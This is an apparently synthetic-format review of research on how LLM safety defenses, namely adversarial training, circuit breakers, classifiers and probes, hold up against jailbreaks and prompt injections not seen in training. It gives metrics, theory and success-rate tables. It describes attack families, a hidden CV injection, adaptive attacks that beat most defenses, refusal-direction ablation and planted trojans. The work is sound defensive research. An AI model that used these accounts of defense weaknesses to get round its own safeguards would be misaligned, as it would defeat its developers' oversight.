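# How well defenses trained on known attacks hold against attacks invented later

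## The defenses, the attacks and what counts as a new attack

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or word fragment. Companies that build these models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. They also connect the models to email, web pages and other places where strangers can leave text. Attackers try to get past the refusals and exploit the connections. Developers collect known attacks and train a defense on them. But attackers keep inventing new ones, so developers need to know how well a defense works against attacks that were not in its training data. Researchers measure this with held-out attacks, which they keep out of training and tuning and use only for testing.

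### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request that its training taught it to refuse. A password game is a harmless analogy. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) includes in its larger benchmark two datasets from the security company Lakera, in which players try to talk a model into revealing a secret password it has been instructed never to reveal. Much as in a real jailbreak, the player has to find a wording that gets the model to do what it should not, although the refusal in the game comes from an instruction rather than from training.

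A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model processes, meant to divert the model from its user's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applicants' CVs. One applicant hides a line of text in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The trick can work because a language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next.

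In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, which defeat the model designer's intent, from prompt injections, which defeat the user's. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "prompt injection" more broadly to include attacks that the user types in, and calls the hidden kind "indirect".

### Where four defenses act

Adversarial training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers generate attacks against the model and train it further to withstand them. The method comes from image recognition. Its premise, as Nasr and colleagues explain, is that training on a varied set of attacks should also protect against attacks outside the set. But Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that such training often fails against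 attacks it did not include and reduces the model's general ability.

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues proposed instead, act on the model's internal states, the patterns of numbers (activations) it computes as it processes text. Training alters the model so that these states break down when it starts to produce a harmful answer, and the answer stops or becomes incoherent. The argument for the method is that an attacker can word a request in endless ways, but every wording that works must produce the internal states that lead to the harmful answer. Developers would then need to cover only the harmful outputs, not the attacks. This needs to be tested, because if a new attack reached the same answer through different internal states, the defense might not activate.

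An input classifier scores text before the model receives it, without changing the model itself. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that a developer can retrain a separate classifier every week, whereas retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training can lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. The crudest form of input filtering is a list of forbidden phrases, which David C warns against because attackers can rephrase without limit. A trained classifier generalizes beyond exact phrases, but only held-out tests can establish how far.

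An activation probe is also a small classifier, but it works on the model's activations. The main probe in Fomin's experiments takes the 4,096 numbers that the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, produces at the end of the user's message. It multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is malicious. By this point the model may have extracted some of the text's meaning, which could help a probe catch an attack in unfamiliar words. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which a customer of a closed model does not have.

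### How researchers score a defense

Researchers usually measure how well a model withstands attacks by the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once. If testers try 100 requests ten times each, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 40 requests, the rate is 5% by the first definition and 40% by the second. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide the difference can get. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that reported a success rate of 89% for one attack, which had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, and 31% for another, which had only one.

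Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and its mistakes may vary with the kind of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks that append gibberish are more likely to produce confused answers that the judge mistakes for compliance. So when familiar and new attacks succeed at different rates, the judge's mistakes may explain part of the difference.

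Input classifiers and probes are detectors, which can miss an attack or flag something harmless. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags. For example, a detector might give three malicious prompts scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four harmless ones scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the operator flags everything above 0.5, the detector catches two of the three attacks and flags one of the four harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 25%. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.75, the detector still catches the same two attacks but flags no harmless prompts.

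AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a detector's performance without depending on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random malicious input above a random harmless one, so random scoring would give 0.5. In the example, the malicious prompt scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

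*Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests* (Yuan, Su and Zhu, 2015) notes that AUC also does not depend on how common the condition being detected is. This makes AUC convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how one will perform in use. If a service receives a million prompts a day, 1,000 of them malicious, a detector that catches 99% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% will raise 990 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, a paper about hospital alarms, makes the same point about rare illnesses. It therefore matters to report how many attacks a detector catches at a fixed, low false positive rate.

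### Five senses in which an attack can be new

The weakest kind of novelty is a new request in a known template. Piet and colleagues divide a reusable jailbreak into an exploit (the text that gets past the model's refusals) and a payload (the request that a user inserts). Changing only the payload produces a prompt that is absent from the training data, although most of its wording is there. A detector can catch it by recognizing the template.

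A new dataset of a known kind of attack changes more. Two groups of researchers may both collect plain harmful requests, but their collections may differ in length, format and tone. These differences can lead a detector to learn shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the attack itself. If every training prompt written as an office email happens to be harmless, a detector can score well by recognizing emails. Fomin's study tested its probe on two similar collections of plain harmful requests, each time leaving the tested collection out of training. The probe caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench.

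The next kind of new attack comes from a new family, which is a group of attacks that use the same technique, such as role-play or optimized suffixes. A defense that has learned to recognize one technique may not recognize another. When Fomin left all plain harmful requests out of training together, instead of one collection at a time, the probe's accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

Other studies find almost no loss at this level. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, a detector of attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. With each of four attack families left out in turn, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the attacks on average and raised no false alarms. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) tests a defense that rescales selected components inside the model. After training only on plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, it blocked 96.44%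 of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% after training on three kinds of attack.

These results deserve some caution. AdvGuard's four attack families share one goal, so generalizing from one to another may be easy. Its harmless prompts for training and testing also came from the same pool, which a detector could learn to recognize. The *AttentionSwitch* figures are averages, which can hide a weak result on one family. The results also depend a good deal on how broadly researchers define a family.

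An attack can also be new because it appeared later. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless prompts from 2023 and ran it, unchanged, on the months that followed. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A later attack may be an old template with small edits or a technique nobody had used before, and harmless traffic also changes over time. Testing in order of time is therefore closer to a developer's real situation than testing on one chosen family of attacks, but it doesn't show which change caused a defense to perform worse. It also covers only the attacks that people invented in that period. NIST cautions that an evaluation measures a model's vulnerabilities at one moment and that the result may change when new attacks appear.

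The hardest case is an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat the specific defense being tested. In all the tests so far, the attacks exist independently of the defense, and the score is an average over them. A detector that stops 99% of a fixed collection scores well on such a test, but an adaptive attacker needs only something that resembles the remaining 1% and can keep trying until it turns up. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defenses, including circuit breakers. They got past most of them with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

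Success at one of these levels does not imply success at the next, because each change removes something the defense could have relied on: the wording of the template, the patterns in a particular dataset, the technique, the period, and finally an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense. The five levels also don't always get harder in order. In Fomin's data, the probe did 9.9 points better on one collection of email injections when its training excluded the other injection datasets as well as that collection, apparently because it had learned something misleading from them.

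### The generalization gap

The generalization gap is a defense's performance on familiar attacks minus its performance on held-out ones. For a detector, performance can be AUC or the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate. For a model that has to refuse, it is the share of attacks the model withstands, or 100% minus the attack success rate. Fomin's probe reached an AUC of 0.996 when a random split put prompts from every dataset into both training and test, and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training, a gap of 8.4 points.

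A small gap doesn't prove that a defense is good. Leaving all the jailbreak datasets out of training together, rather than one at a time, lowered the same probe's accuracy on them only from 70.8% to 69.8%, but it got about three in ten wrong either way. The gap also depends on how hard the held-out attacks are compared with the familiar ones. If they are weaker, the gap can vanish or turn negative even if the defense has learned nothing general. Fomin warns that a classifier with a small gap between random and dataset splits may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it.

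The evidence covers these levels unevenly. Some adversarial training experiments leave out families of attacks and then test the defense on them. Circuit breakers have been tested on benchmark attacks absent from their training, and later by people who set out to break them. For input classifiers and probes, random splits mostly measure performance on familiar material, while splits by dataset or by family test them on new datasets or new families. Timestamped collections supply attacks from a later date. Research on whether attacks share an internal mechanism could explain why protection carries over to new families, but it does not measure how much carries over. Only attackers who adapt to a defense, in organized tests or against deployed systems, show how well it holds against attacks designed for it.

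## Adversarial training tested on attack families left out

Adversarial training is the easiest of the four defenses to test on a new attack family, because its developers know which attacks went into training. They can train a model on one family and attack it with another. Researchers did this with image classifiers for years before they did it with language models. Some theory also describes when protection against one family should extend to another.

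### What the training objective covers

Adversarial training is an optimization problem with a second optimization problem inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x' \in S(x_i)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y_i\big)$$

The $x_i$ are the $n$ training inputs, and $y_i$ is the output the model should give for $x_i$. For an image classifier this is the correct label, and for a language model that receives a harmful request it is a refusal. $S(x_i)$ is the set of altered versions of the input the training attack can produce, including the unaltered input. $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far its output is from $y_i$.

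The inner step, the maximum, searches $S(x_i)$ for the version on which the model does worst. The outer step, the minimum, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those versions. Training alternates between the two, so the attacks always target the current model.

In image recognition, $S$ usually contains every image that differs from the original by at most a small amount. An L∞ attack can change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed limit. An L2 attack has a limit on the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), so it can change a few pixels a lot. For a language model, $S$ might contain a harmful request followed by any suffix of a certain length.

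The objective covers only the attacks in $S$. If training brings it down to 0.05, the worst attack in $S$ causes an average loss of 0.05 on the training inputs. A role-play version of the same request is not the request plus a suffix, so the objective does not include its loss, and any protection against role-play is a side effect of training. Two models can both reach 0.05 even if one refuses every role-play request and the other complies with all of them.

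Even within $S$, the guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory, because finding the true maximum is usually infeasible. Developers instead run a search for a limited number of steps. If the search misses the most damaging attack, the training loss is lower than the true worst-case loss.

### When robustness should extend further

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, derived conditions under which robustness to known attacks reliably extends to unforeseen ones. They compare the set $S$ of attacks used in training with a larger set $T$ that adds attacks the developer did not foresee. $L_S(f)$ and $L_T(f)$ are the model's average loss under the worst attack in each set. $L_T(f)$ cannot be smaller than $L_S(f)$, because the attacker has more attacks to choose from, so they study how much larger it can be.

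To answer it, they treat the model as two parts: a feature extractor $h$, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a classifier $g$, which turns those numbers into an output. They then define the variation of the features:

$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}\ \max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

This is the greatest distance that an attacker can put between the features of two versions of the same input, averaged over inputs. The main theorem is that

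$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where $\sigma$ caps how fast the output of $g$ can change as the features change, and $\rho$ caps how fast the loss can change as the output changes. The reasoning is short. Take the worst attack in $T$ and any attack in $S$ on the same input. Both belong to $T$, so the distance between their features is at most the maximum in the definition. The classifier can stretch that distance by a factor of at most $\sigma$, and the loss by at most $\rho$. Averaging over inputs gives the bound. If both factors are 1, the variation is 0.3 and the loss on known attacks is 0.05, then the loss on the larger set is at most 0.35.

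A developer can't measure $V(h,T)$ without knowing the attacks in $T$, but can measure $V(h,S)$, the variation under known attacks. Dai and colleagues connect the two with an expansion function, $s$. It must satisfy $V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor that the type of model allows, and it must shrink to zero as $V(h,S)$ does. If such a function exists, making the features steadier under known attacks also lowers the bound for unknown ones.

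The result depends on whether an expansion function exists, and sometimes none does. The simplest case is a training set $S$ that contains only the unaltered inputs. Any extractor's features then have zero variation under $S$, but they may still vary greatly under the attacks in $T$, and no function that is zero at zero can bound that variation. Something similar could happen with a language model that has learned to ignore suffixes completely but still responds to a change of persona.

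Dai and colleagues prove that the function exists for linear feature extractors and for attacks that limit the size of a change, as L2 and L∞ attacks do. The proof also requires that the extractor not be far more sensitive to changes in one direction than in another, and it does not cover attacks that reword a request. Because real networks are not linear, Dai and colleagues also measured variation in 315 snapshots of image networks taken during training, and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded all the measurements. That is encouraging, but the attacks in that experiment were all small pixel changes of related kinds. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the function exists for neural networks in general, and that the bound can be too loose to predict the actual loss.

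In their experiments, the side effect also varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a network trained against L2 attacks classified 66.65% of images correctly under that attack. Accuracy was 66.52% when the attacker could also recolor the image, but fell to 0.76% when the attacker could slightly warp the image instead of recoloring it.

Adding a penalty for variation to the training objective, as the theory suggests, raised that last figure to 34.40% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.49% to 85.21%. When the attacker could choose among all the kinds of attack in the test, the penalty raised accuracy from 0.33% to only 11.77%.

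### What happened with image classifiers

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues ran one of the first large tests with attacks deliberately kept out of training. They trained 48 networks against various attacks and scored them on a scale where 100 means matching the best networks trained against the attack being tested. Their held-out score averages six attacks, including simulated fog and snow, warping, and changes to an image's compressed form.

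Training harder against the known attack eventually made the networks worse against the held-out ones. As the size limit in L∞ training rose from 4 to 32, the score against L∞ attacks went up from 72.1 to 88.1, while the held-out score fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Someone who tested only with L∞ attacks would have seen steady improvement over most of that range. Even the network trained at 32 did better on held-out attacks than one with no adversarial training, which scored 14.0.

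L2 training did better, with a held-out score of up to 50.7. Training on both attacks together took twice the computing power and brought the score to 50.9. Combining two attacks that both make small pixel changes apparently adds little, though this is weaker evidence about combining very different attacks. But joint training on L∞ and warping attacks also went poorly, and never scored as well against warping as training on moderate warping alone.

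A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), uses eight held-out attacks and reports plain accuracy. With standard training, a common network called ResNet-50 got 1.6% of images right on average under these attacks. L∞ training raised this to 10.0% and L2 training to 13.9%. The L∞-trained network got 38.9% under an L∞ attack weaker than the one used in its training, about four times its average under the held-out attacks. Both kinds of training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 20 points.

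Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but in their results its whole advantage over L∞ training comes from the attack on compressed images, where L2 training reached 39.7% and L∞ training 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, L2 training averaged 10.2% and L∞ training 10.4%. Which defense appears to generalize better therefore depends on whether the test includes the compressed-image attack.

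Robustness to known attacks was not necessary for robustness to new ones. One large modern network with no adversarial training scored 0.0% against L∞ attacks but 19.2% on the held-out set, where it beat both adversarially trained ResNets. Combining methods also helped. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix, which mixes other pictures into the training images, to L∞ training raised the score on held-out attacks from 37.3% to 45.1%.

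### R2D2: a language model trained on one attack

The best-known language-model counterpart is R2D2, a training method introduced with *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks and defenses. R2D2 generates the attacks it trains on with GCG, which appends an optimized suffix to a request. Because optimizing each suffix takes a lot of computation, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them gradually. At each training step, it runs five rounds of optimization on eight of them, and it refreshes a fifth of the pool every 50 steps. *HarmBench* used R2D2 to train Mistral 7B, a small open model, for 500 steps.

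R2D2 worked very well against GCG, which succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model trained with it, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of similar size. Every attack in the benchmark succeeded less often than it did against the same model without R2D2. But the drop was smaller for some attacks, and the team suggested that developers may need to train on several different ones.

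Zou and colleagues later tested R2D2 alongside their circuit breakers and a refusal-trained version of Mistral 7B. The table gives the attack success rates. Of the attacks listed, only GCG was used in R2D2's training.

| Attack | Refusal-trained model | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 57.8% | 16.5% |
| GCG (optimized suffix) | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% |
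| AutoDAN (automatically evolved prompts) | 93.4% | 21.1% |
| Requests in other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% |
| Prefilled start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| PAIR (rewriting by another language model) | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| TAP-Transfer (prompts found on another model) | 85.8% | 68.7% |

R2D2 withstood 92.2% of GCG attacks and 40.1% of PAIR attacks, a generalization gap of 52.1 points. For TAP-Transfer the gap was 60.9 points. PAIR and TAP-Transfer both succeeded less often than GCG on the refusal-trained model, so the gaps don't seem to arise because they are stronger attacks.

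R2D2's protection extended to some attack families absent from training. Human-written jailbreaks and AutoDAN succeeded against it about as often as plain requests with no attack, so these attacks no longer added much. The refusal-trained model was a weak baseline, complying with 57.8% of plain harmful requests, and part of R2D2's improvement may just be a greater readiness to refuse. That would help least against attacks that make a request look harmless, which PAIR and TAP-Transfer can do because they produce fluent, plausible text.

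The two columns also come from models with different training histories. R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral 7B and received only supervised fine-tuning before adversarial training, while the refusal-trained model is Mistral's own instruction-following version. The difference between the columns therefore measures more than the effect of adversarial training. The comparison in *HarmBench* of training with and without R2D2 isolates that effect better. The gap within the R2D2 column doesn't have this problem, and it is better evidence of how well suffix training transfers to other attacks.

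R2D2 also scored 6.0 out of 10 on a test of general conversation, compared with 7.6 for the refusal-trained model, though the same difference in training affects this comparison. In terms of the theory, suffix training seems to have made the model's features more stable against strange strings of characters but not against fluent rewrites. This is only an interpretation, since the results include no measurements of the features.

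### Moving the attack inside the model

Adversarial training is harder in practice for text than for images. Trainers can use calculus to find the tiny change to an image that does the most damage, but words can't change by tiny amounts, so attacks such as GCG have to search through discrete substitutions, which is slow. Trainers can avoid this search by applying a continuous disturbance to the numbers that the model computes from the text. Embedding-space adversarial training applies it to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens at the model's input.

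Latent adversarial training applies it deeper in the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the method specifically to protect against attacks that the developer has not thought of. With $h$ now standing for the layers before the disturbance and $g$ for the layers after it, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

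The disturbance $\delta_i$ is a list of numbers added to the model's activations, and $\epsilon$ limits its size. Everything else is as before. The inner step looks for the disturbance that maximizes the loss, and the outer step trains the model to give the right output despite it.

The hypothesis behind it is that attacks that look unrelated as text might activate the same concepts in a model's middle layers, which represent the input in a more compressed and abstract form. The space of possible inputs is enormous, so an undiscovered attack can be hard to find by searching through it. Changing the activations directly could make the same failure easy to trigger, and training could then remove it without anyone finding the input.

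The inner step can also reach internal states that no real input produces. Casper and colleagues consider this an advantage because it extends coverage to attacks a developer can't find. But it also means that some of the training goes into states that will never occur. As in ordinary adversarial training, the guarantee covers only disturbances up to size $\epsilon$, in this case at one chosen layer, so it covers a new attack only if the attack's effect at that layer is no larger than $\epsilon$.

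Their image experiment used 18 attacks from the collection by Kaufmann and colleagues. They left out the collection's two standard pixel-change attacks because ordinary adversarial training uses attacks of that type. They trained a ResNet-50 for one pass through the data with ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random disturbances of the activations, each at many strengths. For each network, they plotted accuracy on unaltered images against accuracy under the held-out attacks.

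Latent training produced all of the best trade-offs between the two. Its improvement in the area under the curve of best trade-offs was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training. It also did better than random disturbances, so the benefit came from choosing the disturbances adversarially, not just from adding noise.

In this experiment, ordinary adversarial training often made networks more vulnerable to new kinds of attack. In most runs, most of the networks were less accurate under the held-out attacks than before the training. Kaufmann and colleagues had found the opposite with the same attack collection. Casper and colleagues note that some of their runs brought an improvement, so the results don't contradict each other. The length of training might explain part of the difference. Kang and colleagues, in the earlier version of the image study, trained their networks for 90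 passes through a smaller set of images, while Casper and colleagues briefly adjusted a network that was already trained.

The text result was much weaker. The task was to recognize passages that describe someone being injured, and the held-out attacks were passages people had written to fool such a classifier. Neither latent nor embedding-space training used any text attacks. Latent training improved the area under the trade-off curve by only 1.1% more than embedding-space training. It had an advantage only among the networks that balanced the two goals, and the other methods sometimes did better elsewhere.

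Casper and colleagues also tried to remove trojans, hidden triggers planted in a model through its training data. In one experiment with Llama 2 7B Chat, latent training removed the trojans better than embedding-space training did, and in another it did worse. In some settings, both methods made the trojans more entrenched. Latent training was also hard to tune and sensitive to the choice of layer. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, but human testers have since tried them on a latent-trained model.

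In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined how adversarial training changes Llama 2 7B Chat internally. They compared the original model with two versions given further adversarial training, one in latent space and one in embedding space. For each model they computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then attacked each model by removing this direction from its activations as it ran, and counted how often it still refused. This attack requires access to a model's weights, and none of the three models had been trained against it.

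When the attacker used a direction taken from the model under attack, the embedding-trained model still refused 38.1% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 16.9% for the latent-trained one. Chance could explain the difference between the last two figures, but latent training did not help here, even though it had trained the model against disturbances of its activations.

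The reason may be that latent training concentrated refusal in fewer dimensions, which made it easier to find and delete. In the latent-trained model, two dimensions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the original model. The latent-trained model did somewhat better against directions taken from the other models, but its own direction was the most effective against all three models.

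An evaluator who tested the latent-trained model only with attacks developed on other models would therefore have overestimated its robustness. The 2025 analysis helps clarify what latent training changes, but it does not show that the method protects against unfamiliar jailbreaks. It also provides some evidence in favor of embedding-space training, the simpler method. Both conclusions rest on one small model from 2023.

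### Training on the parts from which attacks are built

If training on one attack protects poorly against others, a developer could instead train on what many attacks have in common. In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old parts. They analyzed 13 known attacks and extracted 21 "meta-operations", basic ways of hiding harmful intent, such as translating the request or replacing words in it.

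This idea is appealing partly because there are too many combinations to train on. Twenty-one operations can form 210 different pairs and 1,330 different sets of three. Collecting examples of every combination would be impractical, but a model that could recognize the 21 operations might handle any combination of them. An attack that looks new but combines known operations would then already belong to the training set $S$ in the min-max objective, or at least lie close to it. An attack built on a new operation would still be outside $S$.

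The training has two stages. The first trains the model on examples that each contain an attack, a written chain of reasoning that identifies the operations in it, and a safe response. The second uses reinforcement learning to reward correct conclusions and consistent reasoning, with a bonus for proposing operations that are not on the list. The bonus is meant to push the model beyond what it has memorized. Unlike R2D2, which has an inner step that searches for the worst attack against the current model, this method trains on a fixed collection of attacks.

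Pu and colleagues tested it against three attacks whose operations the training covered and four others that they classify as unseen. The table shows average success rates on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Seen attacks: undefended | Seen attacks: defended | Unseen attacks: undefended | Unseen attacks: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.5% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 4.2% |
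| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.9% | 0.3% | 90.1% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

The gap between seen and unseen attacks is at most 3.5 points, far smaller than R2D2's. On a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, the defended Qwen2.5-7B refused 8.2% and the undefended model refused 15.1%, so the small gap doesn't come from refusing everything.

Reasoning alone does not explain the result either. Another defense that trains a model to reason about safety let through 7.0% of the seen attacks and 29.1% of the unseen ones on the same model. The reinforcement learning seems to have mattered a great deal, since the four unseen attacks still succeeded between 13% and 33% of the time after the first stage alone.

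Pu and colleagues also varied which attacks the model learned its operations from, using two or three of five methods and testing on the rest. Protection carried over to the other attacks especially well when the operations came from ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, which place a request inside some other task, and less well when they came from PAIR and FlipAttack.

They explain this by saying that an attack that uses a model's function-calling feature hides the request in much the same way as ReNeLLM and CodeAttack do, whereas FlipAttack disguises the text itself. If so, similarity of purpose would matter more than similarity of form. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, and a real test would be to predict in advance which attacks will transfer. But the explanation fits the main experiment, where FlipAttack was the most successful of the four unseen attacks on all three models.

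It is questionable how new the four unseen attacks were. Pu and colleagues describe them as built from operations outside the list, but two of them resemble operations on it. FlipAttack does something close to reversing text, and QueryAttack's approach resembles putting a request into code or another structured format. In a way, this overlap supports the idea that attacks recombine old parts. But it means that the experiment mostly tested new arrangements and variants of known operations, and provides little evidence about attacks that use none of them.

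The scoring also makes the attack success rates look low. An attack succeeded only if the judge, another language model, gave the answer the highest of five scores for harmfulness, so an answer with some prohibited content could count as a failed attack. Pu and colleagues also did not test attacks adapted to the defense, which Nasr and colleagues used to get past most of the defenses they tried. The 2025 result does show that training on a varied set of attacks can help a model resist other fixed attacks, which R2D2, trained on a single attack, gave little reason to expect.

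### Whether larger models generalize better

A larger model might learn more general defenses from the same attacks, so results on small models could understate what adversarial training can do. These studies offer only weak evidence on this question. With the meta-operations defense, unseen attacks succeeded on average 4.2% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 3.6% against the 14-billion-parameter version. The undefended models differed by a similarly small amount, so the drop may not come from better transfer. Llama 2 Chat, which had no training against GCG, was hardly more robust at 13 billion parameters (30.2%) than at 7 billion (31.8%).

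Size made a clearer difference for image classifiers. Kaufmann and colleagues compared three sizes of one network, none of them adversarially trained, and found that accuracy under the eight held-out attacks rose with size, from 9.8% to 14.9% to 19.1%. An older version of the network with a different kind of pretraining improved less, from 5.1% to 10.6%, so size and pretraining both seem to matter. To find out whether size makes adversarial training transfer better, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same attacks and compare how much each gains against the attacks left out.

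## Circuit breakers tested on benchmark attacks and then by people

Circuit breakers are trained on harmful answers instead of attacks, so they should avoid the main limit of adversarial training. In 2024, Zou and colleagues reported that the method cut the average attack success rate on a small open model to below 4%. Later that year, people who attacked the defended model through ordinary conversation succeeded on more than half of the harmful requests they tried.

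### How representation rerouting works

Zou and colleagues use a training method they call representation rerouting, which relies on two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful content that should trigger a breakdown, and the retain set contains examples of behavior that should stay the same.

To build the circuit breaker set, the researchers had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers to them. The training needs to reach the state that produces a harmful answer, but if a model already refuses such requests, the request may put it into a refusing state instead. For such models, they deleted the request and kept only the answer. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3-8B (a small open model from Meta), examples of refusals.

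Training keeps a frozen copy of the original model beside the one it changes. At each step, both models process a batch from each set, and the training compares their activations at chosen layers. For a harmful text $x_s$, the rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos\big(r_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\,r_{\text{cb}}(x_s)\big)\big)$$

where $r_{\text{orig}}$ and $r_{\text{cb}}$ are the activations of the original and the changed model. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. If the original activations were (3, 4), new activations of (4, 3) would have a similarity of 0.96, and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so training gains nothing by pushing past a right angle. The aim is to make the new state as useless as possible for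 continuing the harmful answer.

For a text $x_r$ from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two models' activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r=\lVert r_{\text{orig}}(x_r)-r_{\text{cb}}(x_r)\rVert_2$$

The total loss is $c_s\mathcal{L}_s+c_r\mathcal{L}_r$, and the two weights change as training proceeds. At step $t$ of $T$,

$$c_s=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big),\qquad c_r=\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

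For Llama-3-8B, $\alpha$ was 10 and training took 150 steps. The weights started at 10 for rerouting and 0 for retention, and both ended at 5. Early steps therefore focused on disrupting harmful states, and later steps put increasing weight on preserving everything else. The procedure took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

In one test on Mistral 7B, researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer and compared the model's activations with and without circuit breakers. The activations diverged while the model was still processing that opening. When the opening was lightly disguised, they diverged only after the model had begun generating text.

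### Why the method trains on no attacks

According to Zou and colleagues, refusal training and adversarial training teach a model to enter a refusing state but leave its harmful states intact, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still reach them. They train on no attacks because, in their view, the representation behind a harmful output "is independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". They add that an attacker has to keep control through every step of the model's answer, so each step gives the defense another chance.

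A language model computes its internal state at each word from all the preceding text, including the conversation. The same harmful sentence can therefore have one internal state after a blunt request and another after a long, innocent-looking exchange. Training acts directly only on the states that the examples in the circuit breaker set produce.

Because circuit breakers are trained on harmful outputs rather than specific attacks, they may protect less well against kinds of harm missing from their training data. Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories of harm and trained a separate Llama-3-8B on each. Each model was robust in its own category, but its robustness in other categories depended on how similar they were to the one it was trained on. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities generalized better than training on cybercrime.

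Another of their experiments supports the premise, at least for simple attacks. They trained probes on the same data to detect harmful states while the model was writing, and stopped the answer when a probe detected one. Across plain requests and four kinds of attack, the better probe cut the average success rate on Llama-3-8B from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. Neither defense was trained on attacks, so these attacks must produce states similar to those behind ordinary harmful answers. But the attackers in this test did not know about the probe or try to evade it.

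### The benchmark results

The table shows the attack success rates that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B, the same model with circuit breakers, and Cygnet. Cygnet is the security company Gray Swan AI's further version, which combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling the model's internal states.

| Attack | Original model | Circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
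| Human-written jailbreaks | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TAP-Transfer | 17.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Requests in other languages | 19.3% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
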